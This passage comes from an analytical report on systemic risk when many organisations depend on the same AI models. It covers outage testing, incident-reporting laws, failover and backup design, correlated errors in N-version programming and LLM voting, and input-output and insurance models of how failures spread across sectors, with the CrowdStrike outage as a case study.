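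Cheap outside tests would probably have missed the routing error too, at least in August, when 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers. At that rate, a test that sends one request an hour reaches a wrong server about once in five days, and one unusual result barely changes the average. The border-input method, with 15 requests a day, would have reached one about every eight days. These tests are good at finding changes that affect every request. Any deployer could have checked for the second fault by searching its own drafts for characters from the wrong alphabet, and Anthropic has since added a similar check. It also promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the live service.

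### Incident databases and legal duties to report

Anthropic published its account voluntarily. Bengio and colleagues noted in early 2026 that most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some practices into law.

Public databases of AI incidents depend mostly on what reaches the press. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone and links them to news reports, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both are useful for learning what kinds of failure have occurred. But an error such as a wrong scan date in a discharge letter will rarely make the news, and if it does, the article may not name the model.

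Laws in the European Union and California require some reports. The table lists the main duties under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, and California's SB 53, signed in September 2025.

| | Who must report | What | When and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights | Within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure, to a national authority |
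| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents of the same kinds | Without undue delay, to the European AI Office |
| SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Within 15 days, to the state's Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

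Article 73 takes practical effect only once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply. Deployers of those systems must also tell the provider about serious incidents, which gives the provider some of the information it otherwise lacks about consequences. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents as well.

The public will see little of what is reported. Under the AI Act, authorities do not have to publish individual reports and must protect confidential information. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public-records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

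The thresholds are also high. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage through a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic's three faults would probably not have met either law's definition, since its account mentions poor answers but no injuries. Most outages would not meet them either, because a service that comes back after three hours has not suffered an irreversible disruption, though separate rules on supplier resilience cover some outages. A small fault that reaches thousands of deployers can therefore do a lot of harm in total without causing any single incident that someone has to report.

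Even a complete list of reports would not give a failure rate. If R is the number of reports, s the share of failures that people report and N the number of times people used the model, the rate is

R / (s × N).

Suppose a database holds 30 reports of failures for model A and 10 for model B, and that people have used A 30 billion times and B one billion times. If users report the same share of failures for both models, B fails ten times as often per use as A, despite having a third as many reports. If they report one failure in ten for A but one in 100 for B, B fails 100 times as often. Providers know how much their own models are used but seldom publish this in enough detail, and nobody knows what share of failures is reported.

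To find a fault that several sectors share, someone would have to match incident reports by the AI model involved, as with the answers to supplier surveys. Article 73 of the EU AI Act makes this harder because providers report an incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. Reports of failures in a French hospital and an Italian bank therefore go to different authorities, even if both tools use the same model.

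## Backup models and other forms of redundancy

Once the software company learns that its main model has failed, it needs another way to write the bank's letters. *Redundancy* means keeping a spare way of doing a task so that one failure doesn't stop the work. An idle spare can cover an outage, but catching wrong answers requires a spare that works on the same complaints as the main model all along, and somebody to compare the results.

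A design that suits one of these jobs can be bad at the other. Suppose two models are each unavailable 1% of the time, independently. A company that can use either model has no draft 0.01% of the time. A company that waits for both models to answer before sending a letter is delayed about 2% of the time, about twice as often as with a single model.

### Switching to another provider

*Failover* is an automatic switch to a backup when the main service fails. For the bank's complaints tool it has five steps:

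1. Detect that the main model isn't answering properly.
2. Send the request to the backup.
3. Put the request into a form that the backup can use.
4. Keep the extra requests within the backup's capacity.
5. Return to the main model after it recovers.

The tool can detect a failure from a server error, a message that it has sent too many requests, or no reply within a time limit. A two-second limit would make the tool switch to the backup whenever the main model is a little slow, while a two-minute limit would leave clerks looking at an empty screen. A common compromise is to stop calling the main model for a while after several failures in a row. If 0.5% of requests normally fail, independently of one another, the chance that any given three in a row all fail is 1 in 8 million.

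Sending the request to a second provider takes one line of code, but only if the company already has an account there and the bank's permission to share customers' letters with that provider. The backup also needs the information the main model had. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes an 11-second outage after which a backup took over a conversation without receiving any of the earlier messages. The user had to start again, even though every technical check showed that the service was healthy.

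Pandey and Singh built a program that passes the whole conversation to the backup model and tested it in 750 simulated failures. In 99.2% of them, the backup's reply showed that it had a fact from earlier in the conversation. A version that passed on only the user's last message scored close to zero.

The two researchers present the second version as standard practice, which is doubtful. They say themselves that an existing tool, LiteLLM, sends the backup an identical copy of the failed request, and a request in the usual format contains the whole conversation. The comparison therefore shows how badly a poor design can fail, but it doesn't show how much better their program is than its rivals. Both researchers work for Metriqual, which runs a switching service of this kind.

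Remembering a fact is also easier than taking over a task partway through. If the main model ordered a refund before it failed, a backup that sees only the messages might order it again.

Providers expect requests in different formats. OpenAI's API accepts standing instructions in the same list as the conversation, for example, while Anthropic's takes them separately. A short program can convert one format into the other, but the two models can still interpret the same instructions differently. The software company may have spent months adjusting its instructions until the main model stopped admitting fault. It has to adjust them separately for the backup, test the backup on old complaints, and test again whenever either provider changes its model.

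When many customers switch to a backup together, the most likely problem is a lack of spare capacity. In a test with 100 simultaneous conversations, Pandey and Singh found that retrying at fixed intervals could lock their program out of the backup permanently. Suppose the backup accepts one request a second from a company and counts rejected requests towards that limit. If 100 conversations each retry every second, the company stays over the limit for as long as they keep retrying.

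The usual remedy is to double the wait after each rejection. After seven doublings, a one-second wait becomes 128 seconds, and the 100 conversations together send less than one request a second. Each wait must also be partly random, or all 100 requests would arrive at the same moment.

Switching back to the main model needs similar care. If the tool moves all its requests back as soon as the main model responds, the sudden load may help cause another failure. If the model keeps recovering for only a minute at a time, the tool would keep switching back and forth. It is safer to send back one request in 100, then one in ten, and then the rest. The company should also record which model wrote each letter, in case somebody later finds a mistake that only the backup makes.

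### How much a second model adds

With p as the share of time that each model is down and β as the share of its failures that also take down the other model, both models are down for about

βp + ((1 − β)p)²

of the time. The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap. If p is 1% and a tenth of failures share a cause, this is 0.1% + (0.9%)², or about 0.11%. That is roughly eleven times the 0.01% for independent models.

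| Arrangement | Time without a model | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1% | 88 |
| Two models, independent | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two models, a tenth of failures shared | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| Three models, a tenth of failures shared by all three | 0.10% | 8.8 |
| Two models, a tenth of failures shared, and the switch works 95% of the time | 0.15% | 13 |

Even with shared failures, the second model removes almost nine-tenths of the lost hours. The third removes less than one more hour, because the total cannot fall below βp however many models are added. After buying a second model, the company would gain more by making the switch work every time, or by finding a backup that shares fewer causes of failure with the main model. The outages of 3 September 2026 showed why such a backup is hard to find, since Claude and Grok may have shared a data centre through a lease that customers had no reason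 to study.

The company can't easily measure β either. To show by the rule of three that two models are down together on no more than 0.01% of days, it would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a joint outage. Butler and Finelli of NASA similarly concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates needed for software on which lives depend.

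### Programs written separately

Long before foundation models existed, people tested the assumption that redundant systems give wrong answers independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. With three versions, the vote can be wrong only if at least two make a mistake on the same input, which would almost never happen if mistakes were independent.

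Knight and Leveson reported the classic experiment in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the specification for a small missile-defence program that had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

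Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, at least two programs would be expected to fail together on 127 inputs.

Students who had never met made the same mistakes. One task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. They do if the angle is 180 degrees, which puts that point in the middle, or zero, which puts it at the end. More than one student forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, whoever is solving it. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

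Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that the critics had misdescribed it. The two researchers had tested one small problem, mostly with inexperienced programmers, and said the result did not mean that the method never works.

Their tables suggest that voting would have worked rather well. If a vote among three programs counts as wrong whenever two or more of them fail, the average across all possible groups of three would have been about 37 failures per million inputs, compared with 702 for the average single program. Voting would therefore have cut failures by a factor of 19. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on about one input in a million, a reduction by a factor of several hundred.

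*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. Twenty-three models each wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 versions passed the 200 opening tests.

| | Students, 1986 | AI models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
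| Number expected if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Failures per million, average program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures per million, average vote of three | 37 | 131 |

Individually, the AI models' programs failed less often, but voting reduced their failures only threefold. The published totals would match exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and another pair both failed on ten more. In that case, any group that included at least two of the 18, as 31% of the possible groups do, would be wrong on all 419 inputs.

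Most of the shared failures came from the part of the specification that requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, thin triangle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Models from different companies made this mistake, and in different programming languages. Ron and colleagues attribute much of the overlap to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. The models may also have learned the mistake from the same code.

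Voting was very good at containing one bad program. The worst AI-written version failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures in the experiment, but no group that included it failed on more than 419. A vote can protect a deployer who doesn't know which of its models is the bad one, but not when two of the three models make the same mistake.

### Voting on answers

Two programs' outputs can be checked for an exact match, but two good letters to the same customer will differ in almost every sentence, so the bank can't take a vote on whole letters. It could ask each model for the date of the complaint and the sum owed, and compare those.

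In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, individually and by voting, on 305 multiple-choice questions written by law students and experts. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Manrique and colleagues conclude from this that the models collectively know the answers, but that no unsupervised way of combining the models can recover that knowledge.

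The 98.4% is much less impressive than it sounds, because each question had four options. If 15 people guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵). Several of the hardest questions were also unfair, since they referred to a document that the models had not received, and one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)".

The claim that voting does not help is also too strong. The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat 11 of them. Someone choosing among them without knowing how good they were would usually have done better with the vote. But if the software company has a few hundred old complaints with known answers, it can find the best model and use that. Manrique and colleagues gave every model an equal vote, including one that scored 57.7%. They did not report a vote among only the top few, which a careful company would try.

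Weak models can make a majority vote less accurate than the best model alone, even when their errors are independent. For example, if one model is right 90% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 86.8% of the time. But weakness alone can't explain the Colombian result, because fifteen independent models that were each right 75% of the time would produce a correct majority on about 98% of questions.

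Many systems also treat agreement as a measure of confidence, and send an answer to a person only when the models disagree. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this with 265,000 answers from three OpenAI models. 53 people on a graduate computing course collected the answers, putting each question to a model 50 times. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its most common answer was wrong 52% of the time over the whole set, so strong agreement gave the user very little information about whether an answer was right.

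Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step. Its most common answer was wrong 42% of the time overall and 28% of the time when agreement was high. Some of the agreement was on the option's letter rather than its content. After Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the smaller model's most common answer kept the same content in only 35% of cases.

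Agreement between models from different companies was not much safer. GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of 46 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten, about twice as often as chance would predict. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 and chose the same wrong option on six, which could be luck. The samples are tiny, a few of the questions may have had the wrong answer marked as correct, and GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025. A newer model that finds these questions easy would be wrong far less often when it agrees with itself. The 48% is a reason for caution on questions near the limit of a model's ability, not an estimate of the error rate for the bank's letters.

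Ding did find that agreement can be used to save money. A system that stopped asking once the answers had settled needed an average of 20 attempts per question instead of 50, and its majority answers were no worse. However, systems that passed uncertain questions to GPT-4.1 got at most 36% right, compared with 40% for the smaller model alone, because GPT-4.1 was no better at the hard questions.

### Training models that fail on different cases

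If existing models make the same mistakes, a developer might try to train several that don't. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, study when this is possible with a single set of training data for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. The aim is to train k models that are each accurate and very unlikely to all be wrong about the same person.

How much backup models help depends on where the mistakes come from. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that looks risky but repays reliably. The chance that a set of N past loans contains nobody from the group is 0.999ᴺ, which is 37% for 1,000 loans, 5% for 3,000 and 0.1% for about 7,000. If the group is missing, nothing in the data distinguishes its members from people who don't repay, so all the models trained on that data may reject them, however many models there are.

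Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. In the worst case, reducing the chance that all the models fail on a given person to γ requires at least on the order of log(1/γ) times as much data as one accurate model needs, whatever training method the developer uses.

Other mistakes come from chance within the training itself, such as the random numbers from which a model starts. Training again on the same data with new random numbers then gives a fresh chance of getting the case right. The proof needs a property called *pointwise replicability*: if the developer keeps the random numbers and draws new data from the same source, the model's answer on any given case changes with a probability of at most ρ. The mistakes then depend mostly on the random numbers. If q is the chance that one model is wrong about a case, and q is below a half, the chance that k models trained on the same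 data are all wrong is at most

(2q + √ρ)ᵏ,

for all but a share √ρ of the possible datasets. With q at 5%, ρ at 0.01% and three models, the limit is 0.11³, or about 0.13%, and it holds for at least 99% of datasets.

The data needed for this guarantee grows at least roughly as fast as 1/ρ², so cutting ρ to a tenth takes about 100 times as much data. Cohen and colleagues say that developers who don't need replicability for its own sake should usually give each model a separate part of the data. The chance that k such models all fail on a case is qᵏ, or 0.0125% for three models when q is 5%.

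Training models on separate parts of the data also has a drawback, since three models of the same quality need three times the data. If the total is fixed, each model learns from less and makes more mistakes by itself. Cohen and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that, in some cases, two models each trained on half the data still fail together less often than one model trained on all of it and used twice. The theorem applies when some rule of the kind being learned fits the data perfectly, which is rarely true of data on loans or complaints.

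The paper contains proofs but no experiments, and its setting differs from that of foundation models, which write text and learn from much of the same internet. The paper also notes that models built on one pretrained model have an extra source of shared error. If there is a 1% chance that the pretrained part makes every model built on it misjudge a certain kind of case, building more models on it can't bring the joint failure rate below 1%. This floor corresponds to βp in the calculation for outages. The software company can't use any of these methods itself, because it buys its models ready-made.

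### Working without the model

Some older systems that compare two programs respond to disagreements without trying to work out which program is right. According to Knight and Leveson, the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control its wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differed too much for too long, the system disconnected itself and the crew used backup procedures. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

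This needs only two versions, and it works because a stopped train is safe and a flight crew can land without the system. Similarly, if two models read different dates in a discharge letter, a hospital could hold the letter until a doctor has checked it. A tool that decides which emergency patients to see first can't be paused in this way, because the delay itself does harm, so it needs a fallback that keeps working.

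The simplest fallback is people, but it is limited by how many letters they can write. Suppose the bank has ten clerks who each check 50 of the tool's drafts a day. Without the tool, each can write only 15 letters, so a one-day outage leaves 350 of the day's 500 customers without a reply. If each clerk can check 55 drafts a day when hurrying, together they reduce the backlog by 50 a day and clear it in seven working days. After a week-long outage, catching up would take seven weeks. The manual process also has to be separate from the tool. If the complaints are stored in it, the clerks may be unable to read them during an outage.

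Those 15 letters a day are possible only if the clerks still know how to write one. If a fifth of the staff leave every year, only about half of those who used to write letters remain after three years, and they are out of practice. The newer clerks have only corrected drafts. They need to know the bank's rules to do that, but they may be slow at first at writing a letter from scratch, and the bank would discover this on the day of the outage.

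The bank could find out earlier by having clerks write a few letters by hand. A clerk who writes 15 letters a day spends about half an hour on each, compared with nine minutes to check a draft. Writing two letters a week by hand would therefore take each clerk about 40 extra minutes, or 2% of working time. This practice would show the bank that it can do what it has so far only put in writing. Tested exit plans give the same assurance, but few British financial firms have them.

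A second provider used only during outages costs little in fees, because it writes perhaps one letter in 100. Most of the expense is keeping the backup's instructions and tests up to date, and the bank may be tempted to stop paying for that after a year without an outage. Comparing answers from several models costs more from the first day. If a draft costs five cents, using three models instead of one raises the bill for 500 letters from $25 to $75 a day. If the models disagree on 4% of letters and each disagreement takes a clerk ten minutes, clerks spend more than three extra hours a day on them, which probably costs more than the extra drafts.

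Knight and Leveson expected that few projects could afford to duplicate everything, and that most would protect only the functions whose failure does the most damage. For the bank, those are probably the dates and the sums of money. An ordinary program can check these in place of a second model, for example by calculating the interest owed or by reading 4/9/2026 from a British customer as 4 September. The program can have mistakes of its own, but they won't come from the text the models were trained on.

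## Predicting how a failure would spread across sectors

Forecasting how an AI model's failure would affect banks, hospitals and shops together requires knowing which model each relies on, whether their backups would cope if all were needed at once, and how badly problems in one sector would affect the next. A bank can test its own backup without knowing what other organisations have done.

### What a forecast needs

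Such a forecast needs five kinds of information. Some of it is public, but seldom for the same organisations or the same failures.

| Needed | Public data | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A map of who depends on which model | Surveys, mostly of financial firms | Models further up the supply chain, and the work they do |
| The chance and length of each kind of failure | Providers' status pages, for outages | How often withdrawals and wrong answers happen |
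| The correlation between models | Answers to exam questions | Joint outages, and mistakes in real work |
| The time it takes to switch to a substitute | Survey answers about exit plans | Measured times |
| The links between sectors | National tables of what industries buy from one another | Dependence on things that cost little |

Public records of past failures have better information on how long the failures lasted than on the losses they caused. The OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, classifies the event as a limited incident without significant harm beyond the loss of service. It does not estimate what customers in any sector lost.

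Withdrawals are too rare for anyone to estimate a yearly chance, but forecasters can take several weeks as a plausible length from one case. Claude Fable 5 was suspended three days after its launch in June 2026, and the suspension ended on 1 July, according to *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers.

With all five kinds of information, the forecaster would start with the direct loss in each sector. As a share of the sector's normal output, this is

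c = u × w × (1 − s),

where u is the share of output that comes from organisations using the failed model, w is the share of their work that needs it, and s is the share of that work that backups or people can take over. Suppose banks that produce 25% of the sector's output use the model, half of their work needs it, and they can replace a fifth of that. The direct loss is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%. If shops have figures of 20%, 50% and 50%, they lose 5%.

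Surveys give some idea of u, but w and s are mostly guesses. If w for the banks is between 25% and 75%, their direct loss is between 5% and 15%. The value of s also changes during a failure, since an organisation that can replace none of the model's work in the first hour may have found another model by the second week.

### Maps of AI products

A *dependency graph* is a diagram that links each product to the models it uses and each model to the data centres it runs in. Suppose a bank's complaints tool uses model A and switches to model B if A fails. A hospital's tool uses only A, a shop's uses only B, and both models run in the same data centre. A forecaster who knew only each tool's main model would expect a failure of A to stop the bank's and hospital's tools, but the bank's would switch to B. If the data centre failed, all three tools would stop. The graph is therefore of little use unless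 it includes backups and data centres.

No single firm can see enough to draw such a graph. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper about British finance, notes that a firm also can't remove shared dependencies with its own controls.

Outsiders can scan a company's internet traffic and systems for signs of its suppliers. According to Laux and colleagues, such a scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. A bank that uses Claude to draft its staff newsletter could look the same as one that uses it to approve loans. Insurers can also send questionnaires, but Laux and colleagues expect even well-meant answers to be wrong or incomplete, because companies change how they use AI quickly.

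Information about backups is just as uncertain. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, states that most application developers keep a second provider's model ready to take over. If so, a map that shows only each application's main model greatly overstates how far an outage would spread. But an untested backup may not work, and Cursor had problems on 3 September 2026 even though it uses models from several providers.

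### Passing losses from one sector to another

Direct losses are only the start, because a shop sells less if its bank can't process card payments. The *inoperability input-output model* adds up these knock-on effects. *Inoperability* is the share of its normal output that a sector can't produce. The model is

q = A\*q + c\*, which gives q = (I − A\*)⁻¹c\*.

Here c\* lists the direct losses, q lists the total losses, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry in A\* shows how much one sector depends on another. A dependence of 0.5 means that if the second sector loses 10% of its output, the first loses 5% of its own as a result.

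Take banking as sector 1, with a direct loss of 10%, and retail as sector 2, with a direct loss of 5%. Suppose the dependence of banking on retail is 0.2 and that of retail on banking is 0.5. Then

q₁ = 0.10 + 0.2 × q₂ and q₂ = 0.05 + 0.5 × q₁.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives q₁ = 0.11 + 0.1 × q₁, so q₁ is 0.11 / 0.9, or about 12.2%. Retail's total loss is then 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.122, or about 11.1%. More than half of that loss comes from the banks' trouble rather than the shops' own use of the model.

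We get the same answer by following the losses round by round, using the step-by-step form of the model in *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011), a paper on protecting infrastructure. After one round, banking has lost 11% and retail 10%. After two rounds, they have lost 12% and 10.5%, and each further round adds less.

*An Inquiry Into The Economic Linkages Between The Swedish Air Transport Sector* (2023), which used the model to study the Covid-19 pandemic, calculates financial losses by multiplying each sector's inoperability by its planned output. If banking normally produces £100 million a day and retail £200 million, direct losses are £20 million a day and total losses are £34.4 million a day.

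Researchers have used such models for power cuts and other disasters. The hard part of using them for AI is finding the dependence figures. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025), a study of power cuts caused by natural hazards, calculates such figures from national tables of trade between industries. It defines the dependence of sector i on sector j as the share of i's output that j buys. This measures what suppliers lose when their customers stop buying, but the failure of an AI model mainly affects the provider's customers, and then those customers' own customers.

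*C-SWIM* (2026), a model of the economic losses if a solar storm damaged satellites, is closer to what a forecast of AI failures would need. It uses a related method that passes losses forward from suppliers to customers. A separate table gives the fraction of each sector's productivity that depends on each satellite service, so the model can show large losses from the failure of a cheap service. A forecast for AI would need a similar table. The bank in the earlier example spends $25 a day on drafts for 500 letters, which would be a tiny entry in a table of purchases, but without the drafts its clerks fall 350 letters behind every day.

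The inoperability model also assumes that effects are proportional, so that a loss of 20% in banking does twice as much damage to shops as a loss of 10%. In reality, some customers will pay in cash. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) describes an alternative, the computable general equilibrium model, which simulates how a whole economy adjusts and can include substitution. The two models probably give similar results for a three-hour outage, because buyers have little time to adjust. The substitutes that matter in that time are a second AI model and a clerk, and s already includes both.

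### When the dependence figures are doubtful

Nobody has measured how much banking and retail would affect each other in an AI failure, so the dependence figures of 0.2 and 0.5 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The table changes both figures together and keeps the direct losses fixed.

| Dependence figures | Banking | Retail | Total loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large (0.1 and 0.25) | 10.8% | 7.7% | £26 million |
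| As first assumed (0.2 and 0.5) | 12.2% | 11.1% | £34 million |
| Half as large again (0.3 and 0.75) | 14.8% | 16.1% | £47 million |
| Twice as large (0.4 and 1.0) | 20.0% | 25.0% | £70 million |

Overestimates and underestimates of the two dependence figures don't cancel out. Halving both lowers the total by £8 million, while doubling both raises it by £36 million, because losses pass back and forth between the sectors. The equations account for this by dividing by 1 minus the product of the two figures, so the predicted losses grow without limit as the product approaches 1. They exceed the sectors' entire output well before that.

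A forecaster can show this uncertainty by giving each figure a range. Suppose each of the two figures is equally likely to be half the assumed value, equal to it or double it, independently of the other. Across the nine combinations, the total loss ranges from £26 million to £70 million, with a middle value of £34 million and an average of about £40 million. *C-SWIM* does this on a larger scale, with 13 sectors and 10,000 random draws of the dependence figures.

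The calculation shows how much the uncertain inputs affect the answer, but the ranges for those inputs are still a matter of judgement. The direct losses are also uncertain, and every total in the table is proportional to them. If banks and shops lose twice as much directly as the forecaster assumed, the £34 million becomes £69 million.

### Contagion between banks

Contagion models of banks use thresholds instead of proportions. A bank fails when its losses exceed its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first.

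Suppose bank A fails, and lenders recover 40% of what they lent to any bank that fails. Bank B had lent A £30 million, so it loses £18 million. It has only £15 million of capital, so it fails too. Bank C had lent A £10 million and loses £6 million, which its capital of £12 million can absorb. But C had also lent B £20 million, so it loses another £12 million when B fails. Its total loss of £18 million exceeds its capital, so it also fails. If B had started with £20 million of capital, neither B nor C would have failed.

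Central banks have run such simulations on records of real loans. In many of them, direct losses alone rarely brought down a large part of a banking system. The 2008 crisis spread largely by other routes, such as falling asset prices and lenders who stopped lending, which the simplest of these models leave out. A forecast for AI could be wrong in the same way if it included only recorded links.

For AI, the equivalent of capital might be the time an organisation can manage without a service. If a shop has three days' stock, a one-day failure of its supplier's ordering tool barely affects it, but a week-long failure leaves its shelves empty. The inoperability model would predict some loss on the first day, because it assumes that effects are proportional. A threshold model could do better, but it would need data on how long each organisation can hold out. Bank supervisors can look up a bank's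 loans and capital, but no comparable register exists for AI.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a mathematical monograph, adapts several ideas from finance to AI agents. Lenders calculate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance of default, the share of the money they would then lose and the amount at risk. For an AI agent, the monograph instead multiplies the chance of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can affect. It also shows that if many agents share a model, adding more agents can't reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain level.

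For cascades, the monograph uses a *Hawkes process*, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. If each failure causes r others on average, one initial failure leads to an average total of

1 / (1 − r)

failures, including the first. That is two failures if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. Once r reaches 1, the average has no upper limit.

With several sectors, r is replaced by the *spectral radius*, the factor by which effects grow or shrink each round in the long run. In the example of banking and retail, it is √(0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.32, so the effects die out quickly. Doubling both dependence figures raises it to about 0.63, and the effects die out more slowly. A forecast for AI agents would need a measured value, and if the estimate were 0.9 when the true value was 0.95, the predicted cascade would be half as large as the real one.

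### Insurers' estimates of many claims from one event

Insurers worry about *accumulation*, the build-up of policies that could all lead to claims after one event. To estimate it, a modeller lists the insured companies and their suppliers, assumes that one supplier fails for a certain time, works out what each affected company would claim, and adds up the claims. For a policy that pays only after a waiting period, the claim is

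min(L, r × max(0, T − h)),

where r is now the company's loss per hour, T is the length of the outage in hours, h is the waiting period and L is the most the policy will pay. A shop that loses £10,000 an hour and has an eight-hour waiting period would lose £120,000 in a 12-hour outage and claim £40,000. In an outage as long as Grok's on 3 September 2026, three hours and 37 minutes, it would lose about £36,000 and claim nothing.

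*Cloud Down* (2018), by the insurance market Lloyd's and the catastrophe-modeling company AIR Worldwide, applied this kind of model to cloud companies. It covered 12.4 million American businesses and the 15 largest cloud providers, and estimated what the businesses would lose in online sales and orders. If one of the top three providers went down for three to six days, the businesses would lose between $6.9 billion and $14.7 billion, of which insurers would pay between $1.5 billion and $2.8 billion. Manufacturers would bear more than half of the losses. Verisk, AIR's parent company, gives a 95% confidence interval of $11 billion to $19 billion for a central estimate of $15 billion.

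The study also compared its map of dependencies with a cruder method, which uses each provider's market share instead of identifying its customers. The two methods gave roughly the same estimates for broad industries, but for one hypothetical insurer's customers, the average loss was $850 million with the map and $1.1 billion with market shares. Market shares may therefore be good enough to estimate the loss to a whole economy, but a health ministry needs the map to find out which hospitals would lose a service.

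A real outage allows a very rough comparison with the Lloyd's range. On 20 October 2025, a fault in one region of Amazon's cloud disrupted services for up to 12 hours. Actuarial Review, a magazine for insurance mathematicians, reports that it affected more than 70,000 organisations. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) reports that Parametrix, which monitors and insures cloud services, put the loss to US companies at $500 million to $650 million. The Lloyd's range works out at about $2.4 billion a day, or $1.2 billion for 12 hours, which is roughly double Parametrix's estimate.

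The difference is in the expected direction, since the Lloyd's scenario takes down the whole provider rather than one region. But businesses also relied more on the cloud in 2025 than in 2018, and Parametrix's figure is an estimate too. The comparison suggests only that the model has the right order of magnitude. Three days after the outage, CyberCube estimated the insured loss alone at between $38 million and $581 million, a range that spans a factor of about 15.

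### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The best-documented recent case of one supplier's fault reaching many sectors is the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024, which did not involve an AI model. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' Windows computers. At 04:09 UTC that day, it sent an update with 21 data fields to software built to handle 20, and the computers crashed.

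CrowdStrike had nearly 24,000 customers, including almost 60% of the 500 largest American companies. Guy Carpenter, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, says in *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) that CrowdStrike released a fix within about an hour. Airlines still cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights over several days. The fix prevented further crashes, but customers had to repair the computers that had already crashed. An AI outage should usually end sooner, because only the provider has to make repairs.

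*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* checked which hospital services were reachable over the internet and found disruptions at 759 American hospitals. Nearly 1,100 services were affected, although 58.5% of them either had no clinical use or could not be classified. These counts come closer to measuring spread than any of the financial estimates, because the researchers observed the services themselves, but they don't show how many patients received worse care.

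The monetary estimates differ considerably. Carrier Management (2024) reported an early figure from PCS, a Verisk unit that tracks insured catastrophes, and CyberCube and Guy Carpenter published their own. Guy Carpenter also listed a figure from Guidewire Cyence, another modelling company, and Actuarial Review later reported one from Parametrix.

| Estimate by | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
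| PCS | Insured losses | At least $250 million |
| Guy Carpenter | Insured losses | $300 million to $1 billion |
| CyberCube | Insured losses | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| Guidewire Cyence | Economic losses | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| Parametrix | Economic losses in the United States | More than $5 billion |

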